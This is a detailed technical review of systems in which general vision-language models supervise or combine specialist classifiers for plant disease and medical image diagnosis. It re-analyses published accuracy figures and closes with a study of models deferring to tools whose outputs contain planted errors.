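The specialists are two image classifiers, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Both had already been trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers trained them further on each collection of plant images. For a new image, each classifier assigns a probability to every disease it was trained to identify. The software passes on each classifier's three most probable diagnoses, with their probabilities, and adds a few entries from a lookup table, such as the value of the crop.

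The supervisor receives all this along with the image. It returns a diagnosis with reasons, the symptoms it identifies, a risk level and a recommended treatment. Sapkota and colleagues tried two supervisors separately: Google's Gemma 4 E4B, with about 4.5 billion effective parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, with 4 billion. Neither had been trained on these collections.

These models are very small, meant to run on devices such as a farm robot's onboard computer. The researchers also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning because it used up the output limit before reaching an answer. The study is therefore a good test of supervisors that know little about the field, but it can't show much about what strong general reasoning could add.

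Sapkota and colleagues did not test either supervisor without the classifiers, so the domain gap is unknown, though it is probably large. *AgroGround* (2026) tested two models from the related Qwen3-VL series on diseased leaves from PlantDoc, one of the collections used here. Without training on such images, the 2-billion-parameter model recognised the condition 44.1% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 57.5%. ConvNeXt scored 63.9% on its own PlantDoc test, but the two tests differ in images and format.

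Somewhat larger models have the same weakness. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available VLMs, including a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*. The best VLM answered 54.9% of multiple-choice classification questions correctly, while a small classifier trained on ten images per class scored 77.3%. According to *SAGE* (2026), even frontier VLMs struggle to tell similar crop diseases apart because they lack structured knowledge of each crop's symptoms.

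### Accuracy on three sets of images

PlantDoc contains internet photographs of healthy and diseased leaves from 13 plant species, sorted into 27 classes. The other two sets come from a robot that photographed tomato plants with ten cameras as it drove along the rows in North Carolina in July and August 2025. They contain only three classes, all diseases: early blight, late blight and Septoria leaf spot.

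The table gives the number of correct diagnoses out of all the test images. It counts an unusable answer as wrong.

| Test set | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | Gemma as supervisor | Qwen as supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantDoc (252 images) | 149 (59.1%) | 161 (63.9%) | 163 (64.7%) | 164 (65.1%) |
| July field set (403) | 397 (98.5%) | 402 (99.8%) | 400 (99.3%) | 388 (96.3%) |
| August field set (715) | 692 (96.8%) | 703 (98.3%) | 707 (98.9%) | 649 (90.8%) |

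Some of these figures are lower than the published ones. Sapkota and colleagues report 68.5% for Gemma on PlantDoc and 67.2% for Qwen, but those percentages exclude 14 Gemma answers and 8 Qwen answers that contained no usable diagnosis. ConvNeXt answered every image, so over all 252 images Gemma's lead over it falls from 4.6 points to 0.8 (two images). They recommend that a working system retry after an unusable answer, which would probably recover some diagnoses, but they did not measure the effect.

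Across the three sets, Gemma got four more images right than ConvNeXt alone, out of 1,370. Qwen got 65 fewer.

The field scores are probably too high for all the models, especially the classifiers. The robot took pictures up to a second apart, and the researchers divided them at random into training and test images, so a classifier may have trained on a near-copy of a test image. All the late blight pictures came from one field and all the others from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the field as well as the disease, which a supervisor without that training could not do. Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge the near-copy problem and recommend that future tests divide the images by whole recording session.

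### Where the classifiers disagreed

A supervisor that only chooses between two classifiers can change the result only where they disagree. The classifiers disagreed on 105 of the PlantDoc images (41.7%) but rarely on the field sets.

| Test set | Disagreements | EfficientNet right | ConvNeXt right | Neither right | Gemma right | Qwen right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantDoc | 105 | 34 | 46 | 25 | 50 | 54 |
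| July field set | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| August field set | 29 | 9 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 15 |

Sapkota and colleagues emphasise two gains in this table. On the PlantDoc disagreements, Qwen scored 51.4%, compared with 43.8% for ConvNeXt, the better classifier. On the August disagreements, Gemma scored 82.8%, compared with 69.0% for ConvNeXt, a gain of 13.8 points.

These gains amount to eight images for Qwen and four for Gemma. On PlantDoc, Qwen corrected 12 of ConvNeXt's errors and changed 4 of its correct answers to wrong ones. If Qwen were no better than ConvNeXt, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 13. Gemma's gain in August came from 7 corrections and 3 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. The evidence for Gemma's gain may be even weaker than this suggests, since several of the 29 images could show the same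 plant.

The two gains also came from different supervisors. The paper's summary reports the better supervisor for each test set, but a farmer would have to choose one beforehand. Gemma gained four images over ConvNeXt on the PlantDoc disagreements, while Qwen lost five on the August disagreements.

A difference of four or eight images could easily grow or vanish in a second run, because both supervisors' outputs were partly random and the study reports only one set of answers from each. When Ranario and colleagues ran their eight VLMs three times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 44 to 84% of the multiple-choice questions, depending on the model and question format, although overall accuracy barely changed.

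Still, Qwen's choices on PlantDoc look better than guesswork. One classifier or the other was right on 80 of the 105 images, and Qwen chose the right one on 51 of those 80, or 64%. Always choosing ConvNeXt would have been right on 46, or 57.5%. Huai and colleagues' supervisor for chest X-rays needed training to reach about the same rate as Qwen. Qwen reached its rate mainly by following ConvNeXt, which it chose 83 times. It chose EfficientNet only 12 times and was right in 9 of those cases.

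Nobody knows whether the eight-image gain required a VLM. The supervisors had each classifier's confidence, and a one-line program could follow the more confident classifier or average their probabilities. Sapkota and colleagues tested neither rule, although they cite earlier work in which combining classifiers by fixed rules raised accuracy on hard plant images by 3 to 8 points. Until someone tests those rules on the same images, the gain cannot be credited to the supervisor's own analysis of the leaf image.

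Gemma's published explanations strengthen the doubt. In one PlantDoc case, EfficientNet gave early blight a probability of 72% and ConvNeXt gave "tomato leaf" 58%. Gemma correctly chose early blight, citing the higher confidence and the rings it saw on the leaf. It also rejected "tomato leaf" as not a disease and concluded that ConvNeXt had probably mistaken the background for the subject. But "tomato leaf" is PlantDoc's label for a healthy tomato leaf, so it was a possible answer. In the published example from the July set, Gemma again chose the more confident classifier's answer and cited that confidence as a reason.

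Sapkota and colleagues conclude that arbitration helps more where specialists disagree more often. For accuracy over the whole test set, this is almost true by definition, because a chooser can only improve on ConvNeXt when EfficientNet is right and ConvNeXt is wrong. That happened on 34 PlantDoc images, so a perfect chooser could have raised accuracy by 13.5 points over ConvNeXt alone. There were nine such images in August, for a possible gain of 1.3 points, and one in July. The results don't show that supervisors choose better where disagreement is common. The gain per disagreement was larger in August than on PlantDoc, though both estimates are uncertain.

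### When the supervisor rejected both classifiers

On PlantDoc, Sapkota and colleagues found that Gemma rejected both classifiers' first choices in 22 cases and was right in 3 of them (13.6%). Qwen did so in 17 cases and was also right in 3 (17.6%). In the August set, Qwen rejected both in 54 cases and was right in 1 (1.9%). The researchers call this tendency a structural property of current models in this role and conclude that supervisors should not make independent diagnoses.

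These percentages alone don't show that rejecting the classifiers reduced accuracy. A supervisor will tend to reject them on difficult or unusual images, where they are likely to be wrong. If they were wrong on every rejected image, a supervisor that was right on 13.6% of those images would improve accuracy. A fair comparison would use the classifiers' accuracy on the same images, because their average over the whole test set is too high a standard.

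The published totals allow most of that comparison. On PlantDoc the classifiers agreed with each other on 147 images and were right on 115 of them, or 78%. Gemma rejected nine of these shared diagnoses, three of which were right, and Qwen rejected seven, three of which were right. So most of the diagnoses each supervisor rejected were wrong, but the supervisors seldom found the right one. Gemma corrected one of the six errors it rejected, and Qwen corrected none of its four.

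The totals imply that ConvNeXt was right on between five and nine of Gemma's 22 rejections, which include cases where the classifiers disagreed. Gemma was right on three, so rejecting the classifiers produced between two and six fewer correct answers than trusting ConvNeXt would have. This loss is much smaller than a fall from 63.9% to 13.6% would suggest. ConvNeXt was right on between four and seven of Qwen's 17 rejections.

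These counts include unusable answers as well as real rejections. The paper's breakdown of Gemma's decisions covers all 252 PlantDoc images, so it must include the 14 unusable answers. An answer with no usable diagnosis cannot match either classifier, so the software apparently counted all 14 as rejections. Gemma would then have made only eight real rejections, three of them correct. Similarly, 6 of Qwen's 17 rejections seem to be unusable answers, which leaves 11 real ones, three of them correct. These rates, 38% and 27%, rest on too few cases to mean much, but the unusable answers clearly make the supervisors' judgement look worse than it was. They are output faults that a retry might fix.

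None of this accounts for Qwen's poor performance in August. Qwen rejected both classifiers on 54 images. Both had been right on 44 of these, and exactly one had been right on another eight. ConvNeXt alone would have been right on 51 or 52. At most one of the rejections appears to be an unusable answer. The low accuracy on these images does reflect harm caused by Qwen's rejections, and it explains nearly all of Qwen's shortfall.

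The break-even rule shows why the same habit did so much more harm in the field. Of the August images that both classifiers diagnosed correctly, Qwen got 6.4% wrong. GPT-5 spoiled almost the same share in CARE on VQA-Med-2019, but it still corrected more answers than it spoiled because there were many more errors to correct. Both classifiers misdiagnosed only 3 of the 715 August images. Qwen corrected one of them, so spoiling a single correct diagnosis would have cancelled the gain.

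Gemma's results are also evidence against a structural problem. With the same images and classifiers, it rejected both classifiers once in August and never in July. Its instructions were longer than Qwen's, which asked for only the result, with "No thinking. No explanation." The difference could come from the models, the instructions or Qwen's lack of reasoning, and the study can't separate these causes.

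Qwen also overstated the risk. It marked 249 of the August images as critical, although only 146 showed late blight, the only disease the lookup table lists as urgent. Misdiagnosis cannot account for the 103 extra ratings, since Qwen rejected the classifiers only 54 times. Gemma marked 147 images as critical. Sapkota and colleagues take that as a sign of good calibration, but they compared only the totals, and Gemma may have repeated the table's label whenever it diagnosed late blight.

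### Restricting the supervisor to the specialists' candidates

Based on these results, Sapkota and colleagues recommend that the supervisor choose only among the diagnoses that the specialists propose. They suggest enforcing this rule in software by accepting a diagnosis only if it appears among the top few predictions of at least one classifier. They did not test the rule, but they expect it to improve accuracy on all three sets, with the largest gain for Qwen in August.

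The benefit of limiting Qwen to the classifiers' candidates depends on how many predictions count as candidates. The system already passes on each classifier's top three. The field sets contain only three diseases, so a top-three limit would exclude nothing, and Qwen could still make all the same mistakes.

If only the classifiers' first choices count, the rule gives the supervisor no say where they agree. In August, that would have guaranteed 683 correct diagnoses. Qwen was right on 15 of the 29 disagreements. On another nine it made no valid choice between the classifiers, and it might have got some of those right if forced to choose. Qwen's total would have been between 698 and 707, up from 649. ConvNeXt alone got 703 right, so the rule would have removed the damage Qwen did without making it clearly worth consulting.

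A specialist's shortlist probably also helps a general model by supplying candidate names. *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report* (2026) examined the part of these models that processes images and found that its output separates agricultural classes well, which suggests that the harder step is naming the class correctly. Ranario and colleagues found that the same models scored 12 to 28 points lower when they had to name the answer than when they could pick it from a list.

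*Cost-Aware Vision–Language Model Arbitration for Fabric Structure Recognition* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to telling apart 14 kinds of woven and knitted fabric. A general model with 7 billion parameters scored 32.7% when it could choose any of the 14, and 64.4% when it had to choose from three candidates. Much of that gain must come from the specialists, which had eliminated the other eleven. The specialists alone scored 93.9%, so accuracy would have been much lower if the general model had decided every case, even with a shortlist. The paper's system consults a VLM only when the specialists are unsure.

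Under the rule, the supervisor can no longer correct a case in which every candidate is wrong. On PlantDoc, neither classifier's first choice was right on 57 of the 252 images, so a supervisor restricted to first choices could not exceed 77.4% accuracy. With Gemma or Qwen as supervisor, this restriction would have lost few correct diagnoses, because each got only 3 of the 57 right. A supervisor better at diagnosing plant diseases would lose more. Allowing second and third choices would reduce the loss, but Sapkota and colleagues don't report how often the right diagnosis was among them.

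A supervisor could instead be allowed to answer that none of the candidates fits. Small general models use this option badly. Ranario and colleagues removed the right answer from some questions and made "None of the above" the correct choice. When the remaining options were plausible, the models still picked one of them in 32 to 60% of cases. When the options were less plausible, most of the models rejected the list more often, even when it contained the right answer.

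The rule would do the most harm on a disease that the classifiers had never seen. The field classifiers cover three tomato diseases and have no class for a healthy plant, so they must label every plant with one of those three diseases. Both could easily agree on a wrong one. Only the supervisor could override them, and the strict rule would prevent that. No test set in the study contains such a case, so the results show the benefit of the restriction in familiar conditions but don't measure its main risk. In Wang and colleagues' fabric system, a person reviews the conflicts that the models cannot settle, so there is some chance of a correct answer even when none of the candidates is good. But this review would not catch a case where two classifiers confidently agree on the wrong disease, because there would be no conflict to review.

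## Systems that let the general model give the final answer

Some researchers treat the specialists' outputs as advice and let the general model decide. Sapkota and colleagues, by contrast, want supervisors to choose only among their specialists' diagnoses, and Du and colleagues told GPT-5 to leave clinical judgement to CARE's specialists. In GSCo, short for Generalist–Specialist Collaboration, the general model makes the final diagnosis from medical images. *GSCo* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published an expanded version, *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist-Specialist Collaboration*, in May 2026.

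### GSCo: specialists advise and a generalist decides

GSCo has two stages. In the first, He and colleagues built the models. The generalist, MedDr, has 40 billion parameters. They made it by training InternVL, a general VLM, on about 2 million medical samples from radiology, pathology, dermatology and other fields. The specialists are image classifiers of ten standard designs, small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. The researchers trained all ten on each of 20 diagnosis datasets, for a total of 200 specialists.

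In the second stage, diagnosis, the specialists predict a diagnosis and help find similar past cases. To find these cases, a specialist turns the new image into a list of numbers that describes its visual features. Software compares this list with those of the training images and returns the diagnoses of the five closest matches. MedDr then receives the image, the possible diagnoses, the specialists' predictions and the diagnoses of the similar cases, and gives the answer. It doesn't plan anything or pick the specialists, and it can ignore their output.

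The table shows average results from the 2024 version. For each diagnosis, the F1 score combines the share of true cases the system finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across diagnoses.

| Type of dataset | MedDr alone | Best single specialist | Vote of the specialists | GSCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers (6 datasets, accuracy) | 69.3% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 86.2% |
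| One of several answers (8, macro-F1) | 36.9% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| Any number of findings (6, macro-F1) | 14.4% | 20.2% | 16.2% | 22.3% |

GSCo leads in every row, though not on every dataset. According to the paper's abstract, GSCo beat the specialists on all the datasets MedDr had not trained on, but in the paper's tables one specialist did better on breast masses (70.1% against 68.8%) and another on retinal photographs (35.6% against 33.4%). On spine X-rays, which MedDr had trained on, five of the ten specialists beat GSCo.

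GSCo is also an easier test of general models than it first appears, because MedDr had medical training. On the datasets with two possible answers, the best specialist was 38.6 points ahead of InternVL but only 13.6 points ahead of MedDr. He et al. did not try InternVL as the decision-maker, so we don't know whether an ordinary general model could have used the same advice equally well.

GSCo's lead over the vote does not measure MedDr's judgement either, because the vote did not use the similar cases. He and colleagues also ran MedDr on nine datasets with the specialists' predictions but without the similar cases, which allows a fairer comparison. The table sorts these datasets by how far MedDr on its own was behind the vote.

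| Dataset | MedDr alone | Vote of the specialists | MedDr with the predictions | GSCo (predictions and similar cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | 87.3% | 87.0% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Lymph node tissue | 90.9% | 91.3% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| Spine X-rays | 26.8% | 28.5% | 27.8% | 29.3% |
| Retinal scans | 74.6% | 81.6% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Breast calcifications | 51.8% | 65.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
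| Breast ultrasound | 71.8% | 89.1% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Skin lesions | 33.2% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| Skin disease photographs | 30.0% | 58.8% | 57.9% | 59.7% |
| Colon tissue | 23.1% | 97.0% | 93.0% | 96.3% |

Given the same predictions, MedDr averaged 74.7% and the vote 72.7%. Pneumonia X-rays and retinal scans account for the whole difference; on the other seven datasets, the vote was slightly ahead. MedDr was already about as good as the vote on pneumonia, and its training data included the retinal scans. On colon tissue, where MedDr was very weak, letting it give the final answer scored four points lower than the vote. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the domain gap. Adding the similar cases then improved results on all nine datasets, so part of GSCo's success comes from extra evidence that a simpler program could also have used.

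In another experiment, He and colleagues gave two generalists, MedDr and the older medical VLM Med-Flamingo, only the diagnoses of similar cases. A simple vote among those diagnoses scored 91.0% on pneumonia X-rays, 84.0% on breast ultrasound and 67.6% on a second set of retinal scans. MedDr scored 1.6 to 3.9 points higher than the vote, while Med-Flamingo scored 85.3%, 58.3% and 49.4%. Med-Flamingo would have done better on all three datasets by always choosing the majority diagnosis, although He and colleagues conclude that it relied too much on the retrieved cases.

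The expanded version adds a harder test, closer to what a new hospital would face, in which the specialists are trained on one collection and tested on another. SmartX Lab, the group behind GSCo, reports in a summary of the paper that GSCo reached an F1 of 84.2% on skin lesions, compared with 82.9% for the best specialist and 75.5% for MedDr alone. The gain over the best specialist is only 1.3 points. GSCo also writes chest X-ray reports, for which it scored 36.4% on clinical content, compared with 33.0% for a specialist report writer and 30.8% for MedDr alone.

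### CXRAgent: checking each claim against the X-ray

MedDr takes in all the advice at once, and its answer doesn't show why it accepted one prediction and rejected another. *CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, makes that choice explicit. It uses a general VLM, either GPT-4o or Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, as a "director" of six medical VLMs that interpret chest X-rays.

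The director calls one or more of these tools, then checks each of their claims. It restates the claim, lists visible signs that support it and signs that count against it, and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. In one example, MedGemma reported that the upper right lung was overinflated. The director looked for the usual signs, such as a flattened diaphragm, found none and marked the claim as poorly supported. When its confidence is low, the director tries another tool or words its conclusion cautiously. For harder cases, it also sets up a team of virtual experts, such as a cardiologist and a lung specialist, before writing the final answer.

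Lou and colleagues added these parts one at a time on CheXbench, a set of chest X-ray questions.

| Version | GPT-4o as director | Qwen-VL-Max as director |
|---|---|---|
| Director alone | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| With tools | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| With tools and checking | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| With tools, checking and team | 66.3% | 67.0% |

The best single specialist, CheXagent, scored 61.8%. The director and tools are the same in the second and third rows, so the gains of 3.8 and 2.4 points come from checking. Unchecked tools barely helped GPT-4o. But checking also makes the director spend longer on the image, and Lou and colleagues did not test whether a second look without tools would have helped as much.

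Another experiment suggests that the director is not very good at telling true claims from false ones. Lou and colleagues took questions with four possible diagnoses and presented each option as a tool's output, so three of the four "tools" were always wrong. On one dataset, where guessing would give 25%, checking raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 25.6% to 27.7% and Qwen's from 26.1% to 31.8%. On another, it raised GPT-4o's from 42.0% to 46.2% and Qwen's from 43.7% to 45.6%. Alone, GPT-4o had scored 29.7% and 49.7% on the same kind of question, so even with checking, the false claims made it less accurate than it was without tools.

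Lou and colleagues also asked five radiologists to compare reports in pairs. The radiologists judged CXRAgent's report more accurate than LLaVA-Rad's in 50.8% of comparisons and less accurate in 42.8%. On completeness, they preferred LLaVA-Rad's report slightly more often. LLaVA-Rad is one of CXRAgent's tools, so the rest of the system improved LLaVA-Rad's reports only a little.

### HetMedAgent: weighing evidence and calling a clinician

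HetMedAgent calculates its confidence and sends doubtful cases to a doctor, whereas CXRAgent's director chooses words to rate confidence. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) presented HetMedAgent at the machine learning conference ICML in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*. The system's general model, GPT-4o, combines the patient's history with text reports from two specialist models. One specialist interprets the written measurements from a heart ultrasound, and the other reads an image of an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

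The system gives each specialist i a confidence cᵢ, the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to each successive piece of its text. It also gives each one a conflict score,

δᵢ = 1 − the average over the other specialists j of (1 + sim(i, j)) / 2,

where sim(i, j) measures how close the two findings are in meaning, from −1 to 1. The specialist's weight is

wᵢ = softmax(log cᵢ + log(1 − δᵢ)) = cᵢ(1 − δᵢ) / Σⱼ cⱼ(1 − δⱼ).

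A specialist gets more weight if it is confident and agrees with the others. These weights appear as notes beside the findings in GPT-4o's prompt, and GPT-4o determines how to use them.

With only two specialists, though, the conflict scores have no effect on the weights. Each disagrees with the other by the same amount, so δ₁ = δ₂ and the terms cancel. Specialists with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 whether they agree or contradict each other. Wang and colleagues found that weighting improved results by about 2 points over treating the findings equally, but in their heart experiments the gain must come from the confidences. They acknowledge that the method needs tests with more than two specialists.

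Conflict does matter for the decision to call a doctor. The system computes an uncertainty score,

U = (U_conf + U_conflict + U_coherence) / 3.

The first term is 1 minus the highest confidence among the specialists, the second is the average conflict score, and the third is higher when successive steps in GPT-4o's reasoning are less similar in meaning. If U exceeds a threshold θ, a clinician reviews the case. Afterwards the threshold changes by

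θ ← θ + 0.001 × (1 − 2m),

where m is 1 if the clinician changed the decision and 0 if not. An accepted decision raises the threshold slightly, so the system handles more cases alone. A changed decision lowers it.

This rule allows a lot of error. If clinicians change a share q of the decisions they review, the threshold moves by an average of 0.001 × (1 − 2q), so it rises whenever q is below one half. Clinicians who corrected 40% of the decisions sent to them would therefore see fewer cases over time, until about half of those they saw were wrong. Errors in cases below the threshold never reach a clinician, so they can't lower it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule ignores how serious a mistake would be and that confidence in the wording of a finding is not the same as clinical correctness.

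The system was tested on three yes/no predictions across 613 cases of heart disease, without any clinician's help. AUROC is the probability that the system scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Prediction | Meditron, a medical language model (AUROC) | MedAgents, a team of language models (AUROC) | HetMedAgent (AUROC) | HetMedAgent (F1) |
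|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission within 180 days | 0.801 | 0.823 | 0.866 | 0.844 |
| Heart failure as the cause | 0.723 | 0.751 | 0.801 | 0.757 |
| A stay of six days or more | 0.673 | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.719 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that combining general and specialist models works better than using either alone. Their results support this only for general models, because the specialist heart models wrote findings but did not make the three predictions. A simple classifier trained on those findings might have done as well as GPT-4o. The closest test of this used 668 chest X-ray cases, where HetMedAgent with one specialist reached an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.783 for a trained classifier that combined image and text.

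With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the system referred 114 of the 613 cases (18.6%). GPT-4o's F1 was about 1.5 times as high on the cases the system kept as on those it referred, so the score picked out harder cases. With an adaptive threshold, the system referred 97 cases and the ratio rose to about 1.7. The test used the correct answers from the records in place of a clinician's judgment. A real clinician would sometimes approve a wrong decision, which would raise the threshold when it should fall.

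### VERA and V-REX: whether specialists are still needed

In *Visual Harness Scales General VLMs to Medical Images*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) suggest that the general model may mostly need better tools, whereas the previous three systems are built on the assumption that it needs specialists. Their system, VERA, has no specialist models. It uses a general VLM without further training and gives it software for moving through a scan, zooming in and taking measurements. A memory stores every image and measurement for later use.

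VERA also tracks what the VLM might have missed. It divides the scan into cells and gives each one an expected number of undetected findings, m. After each view, the number falls to

m × (1 − qf),

where f is the share of the cell that the view covered and q is higher for sharper views. A view with q = 0.8 that covers half the cell leaves 60% of the original estimate. Once the VLM has submitted an answer, VERA sends it back to poorly searched areas if the total is still too high.

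A verifier then handles doubtful findings, such as a blood vessel that looks like a nodule. The VLM examines each candidate and states a verdict with confidence s. The verifier multiplies the odds that the finding is real by

[ρs + (1 − ρ)/2] / [ρ(1 − s) + (1 − ρ)/2],

where ρ reflects how thoroughly the VLM inspected the candidate. Starting from even odds, a verdict with 90% confidence raises the probability to 90% if ρ = 1 but only to 70% if ρ = 0.5. The formula discounts hasty judgements. It has no defence against a careful judgement that is wrong, because the verdict and the confidence both come from the same VLM.

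Wan and colleagues tested VERA on 11 tasks and compared it with five medical VLMs without such tools. The table covers six of the tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the general model.

| Task | Best medical VLM | GPT-6.1 Sol alone | GPT-6.1 Sol with VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding lung nodules | 0.0% | 10.8% | 69.2% |
| Finding and measuring kidney lesions | 51.2% | 66.2% | 87.5% |
| Finding and measuring lung tumours | 68.8% | 63.7% | 81.2% |
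| Measuring the heart on ultrasound | 27.5% | 70.8% | 63.7% |
| Identifying 18 findings on chest CT | 48.0% | 41.4% | 49.2% |
| Detecting cancer in lymph node slides | 81.2% | 53.1% | 78.1% |

(GPT-6.1 Sol worked on smaller subsets of the nodule and ultrasound cases because of its cost.)

With VERA, GPT-6.1 Sol beat every medical VLM on 10 of the 11 tasks. Its largest gain by far was in finding lung nodules. In the paper's examples, a model without VERA receives only 16 slices of a scan, and a nodule a few millimetres wide can easily fall between them. The medical VLMs' score of zero on nodules may therefore be due more to missing slices than to a lack of medical knowledge. On the two tasks that require only a diagnosis, GPT-6.1 Sol only roughly matched the best medical VLM, even with its tools. The slide task has just 24 cases, so a three-point difference there means very little.

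Tools help less when the general model is weaker. Qwen3.8-27B, which is about as large as the biggest medical VLMs in the test, improved on all 11 tasks with VERA but still scored below a medical VLM on four, including both diagnosis tasks. Gemma 4-31B got worse with VERA on six of the 11.

*V-REX* (Elsner, McNally and colleagues, 2026) is evidence against letting the general model give the final answer. They built a small specialist that writes reports on animal X-rays and trained it on 15 million image-text pairs from a private collection. They scored each report by how well its findings matched those in a vet's report. The light version of V-REX, which has 504 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.39 after a week's training on one processor, compared with 0.20 for OpenAI's o3, a general model from 2025.

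Elsner and colleagues conclude that a small, well-designed specialist can beat far larger general models. But when they trained PaliGemma, a general VLM with 3 billion parameters, on the same reports as V-REX, both models scored 0.38 after five days. This supports the narrower claim that a specialist can match a model six times its size after the same training time. V-REX's advantage over o3 probably comes mainly from the 15 million examples.

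| Comparison | The same for both | Different |
|---|---|---|
| General VLM with and without VERA | Model and cases | Tools, access to the scan, chances to revise |
| VERA and medical VLMs | Cases | Model, tools, access to the scan |
| V-REX and o3 | Test reports and grading | Training data, size, familiarity with how vets write reports |
| V-REX and retrained PaliGemma | Training reports and training time | Size, design, image encoder already trained on animal X-rays |

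None of these comparisons tests a current general model with good tools against a specialist built for the same task. Wan and colleagues took their nodule scans from LUNA16, a challenge for nodule-detection algorithms, but did not test any of those algorithms. They also reported only the share of nodules found, not the number of false alarms. Elsner and colleagues tested o3 without tools and also used it for the grading.

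Broadly, the evidence still suggests that general models match or outperform medical VLMs at finding and measuring things in common kinds of scan, provided they have tools and are strong enough to use them. Specialists keep an advantage where they have many examples that general models have probably never seen, as with animal X-rays. VERA's results are too close and its samples too small to show which kind of model is better at diagnosis from human scans. VERA therefore weakens the case for adapting a large VLM to medicine more than the case for small classifiers like GSCo's, which it was not tested against.

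### Combining sources and ignoring the best one

The strongest reason to give a general model the final answer is that some questions need evidence from several sources. In HetMedAgent, GPT-4o alone averaged an AUROC of 0.671 over the three predictions. Adding the ultrasound specialist raised this to 0.752, adding the ECG specialist raised it to 0.734, and adding both raised it to 0.798. Neither specialist predicts hospital admissions, so a supervisor that could only choose between the specialists' answers could not have predicted them.

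The general model may keep its own answer when it should use a specialist's. SmartX Lab reports that MedDr kept a correct first diagnosis of lymph node tissue 94.5% of the time when the advice contradicted it. On pneumonia X-rays, contradictory advice led it to correct a wrong first diagnosis 81.0% of the time. Both figures are encouraging, but they come from different datasets. A model that rarely changed its diagnosis would also score well on the first, so a fair test needs both figures for the same set of images.

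CXRAgent shows how much accuracy a system can lose when its director doesn't use the best specialist's answers. On CheXbench questions about the direction from which an X-ray was taken, CheXagent, one of the system's six tools, scored 97.5% by itself. The full system scored 87.7% with Qwen as director and 74.0% with GPT-4o, which scored 79.0% without tools. On one set of yes/no questions about disease, CheXagent scored 76.0% and the Qwen version 60.5%. Passing on CheXagent's answers in these two categories would have raised the Qwen version's overall score by 2.3 points, about as much as all its checking did. Lou and colleagues don't report how often the director called CheXagent on these questions, so it's unclear whether the director didn't call it or rejected its answers.

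## What supervisors do when a specialist tool is wrong

CXRAgent's director lost accuracy by passing over a specialist that was right. A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake, misplaced deference, by accepting a specialist's wrong output even when the supervisor would have been right on its own. Ordinary tests measure this poorly because they don't control when the specialist errs. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 general models three kinds of tool, planted errors in the tools' outputs, and checked whether the false content reached the models' final answers.

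### Planting errors in three tools

The first tool was web search, which was used for 418 factual questions, such as who is chancellor of Germany. Each search returned up to five results, which another model had rewritten to support a false answer. The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that summarised papers and novels. The researchers changed one claim in each summary. The third tool ran Python code for arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a fixed factor and, in half the problems, also reversed the sign.

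| Tool | Level | Planted error | Misplaced deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | A plausible wrong answer, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz | 56.4% |
| Search | 2 | The answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" | 6.6% |
| Search | 3 | An invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or an absurd number | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | 1 | A false claim in place of a true one | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | 2 | A false claim added to the true ones | 19.9% |
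| Code | 1 | A result wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 33.5% |
| Code | 2 | A result wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 22.7% |

Yang and colleagues call the last column an "override rate" because the tool's answer replaces the model's own, the opposite of a supervisor overriding a specialist. They first gave each model every task three times without the tool, and counted a task as one the model could do alone if it was right at least twice. The rate is the share of those tasks on which the model gave the planted error as its answer when using the tool.

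The models did not give an answer before using the tool, so the rate doesn't directly measure how often they changed their answers. Still, a model that is usually right without the tool would seldom make the planted error on its own, except perhaps where that error was an outdated answer.

The search and sub-agent levels differ in the kind of error, while the code levels increase the size of the same error. In search, the models mostly rejected answers of the wrong type, such as "11" when the question asked for a chancellor, but they accepted invented answers four times as often. A sub-agent summary at the second level still contained all the true claims, so a model could leave out the false one just by being brief. In code, the models caught larger errors more often, but even when a result was wrong by more than a factor of two, they used it in place of an answer they could work out themselves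 23% of the time.

### When deference is reasonable

The models' reliance on the search results was partly sensible. The rewriting removed the correct answer from everything the search returned, so a model that searched again found more support for the false one. When facts can change, a model should usually rely on five recent web pages over its own memory. However, the rate also exceeded 50% for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results.

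The measure can be misleading, as a harder reading test shows. Seven models used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents they could not see. They adopted the report's error on 91.9% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. But guessing among four options would give the right answer at least twice in three attempts on about 16% of questions, so some of those correct answers were probably luck. The models also had little reason to doubt the report, because the sub-agent had read the document and they had not.

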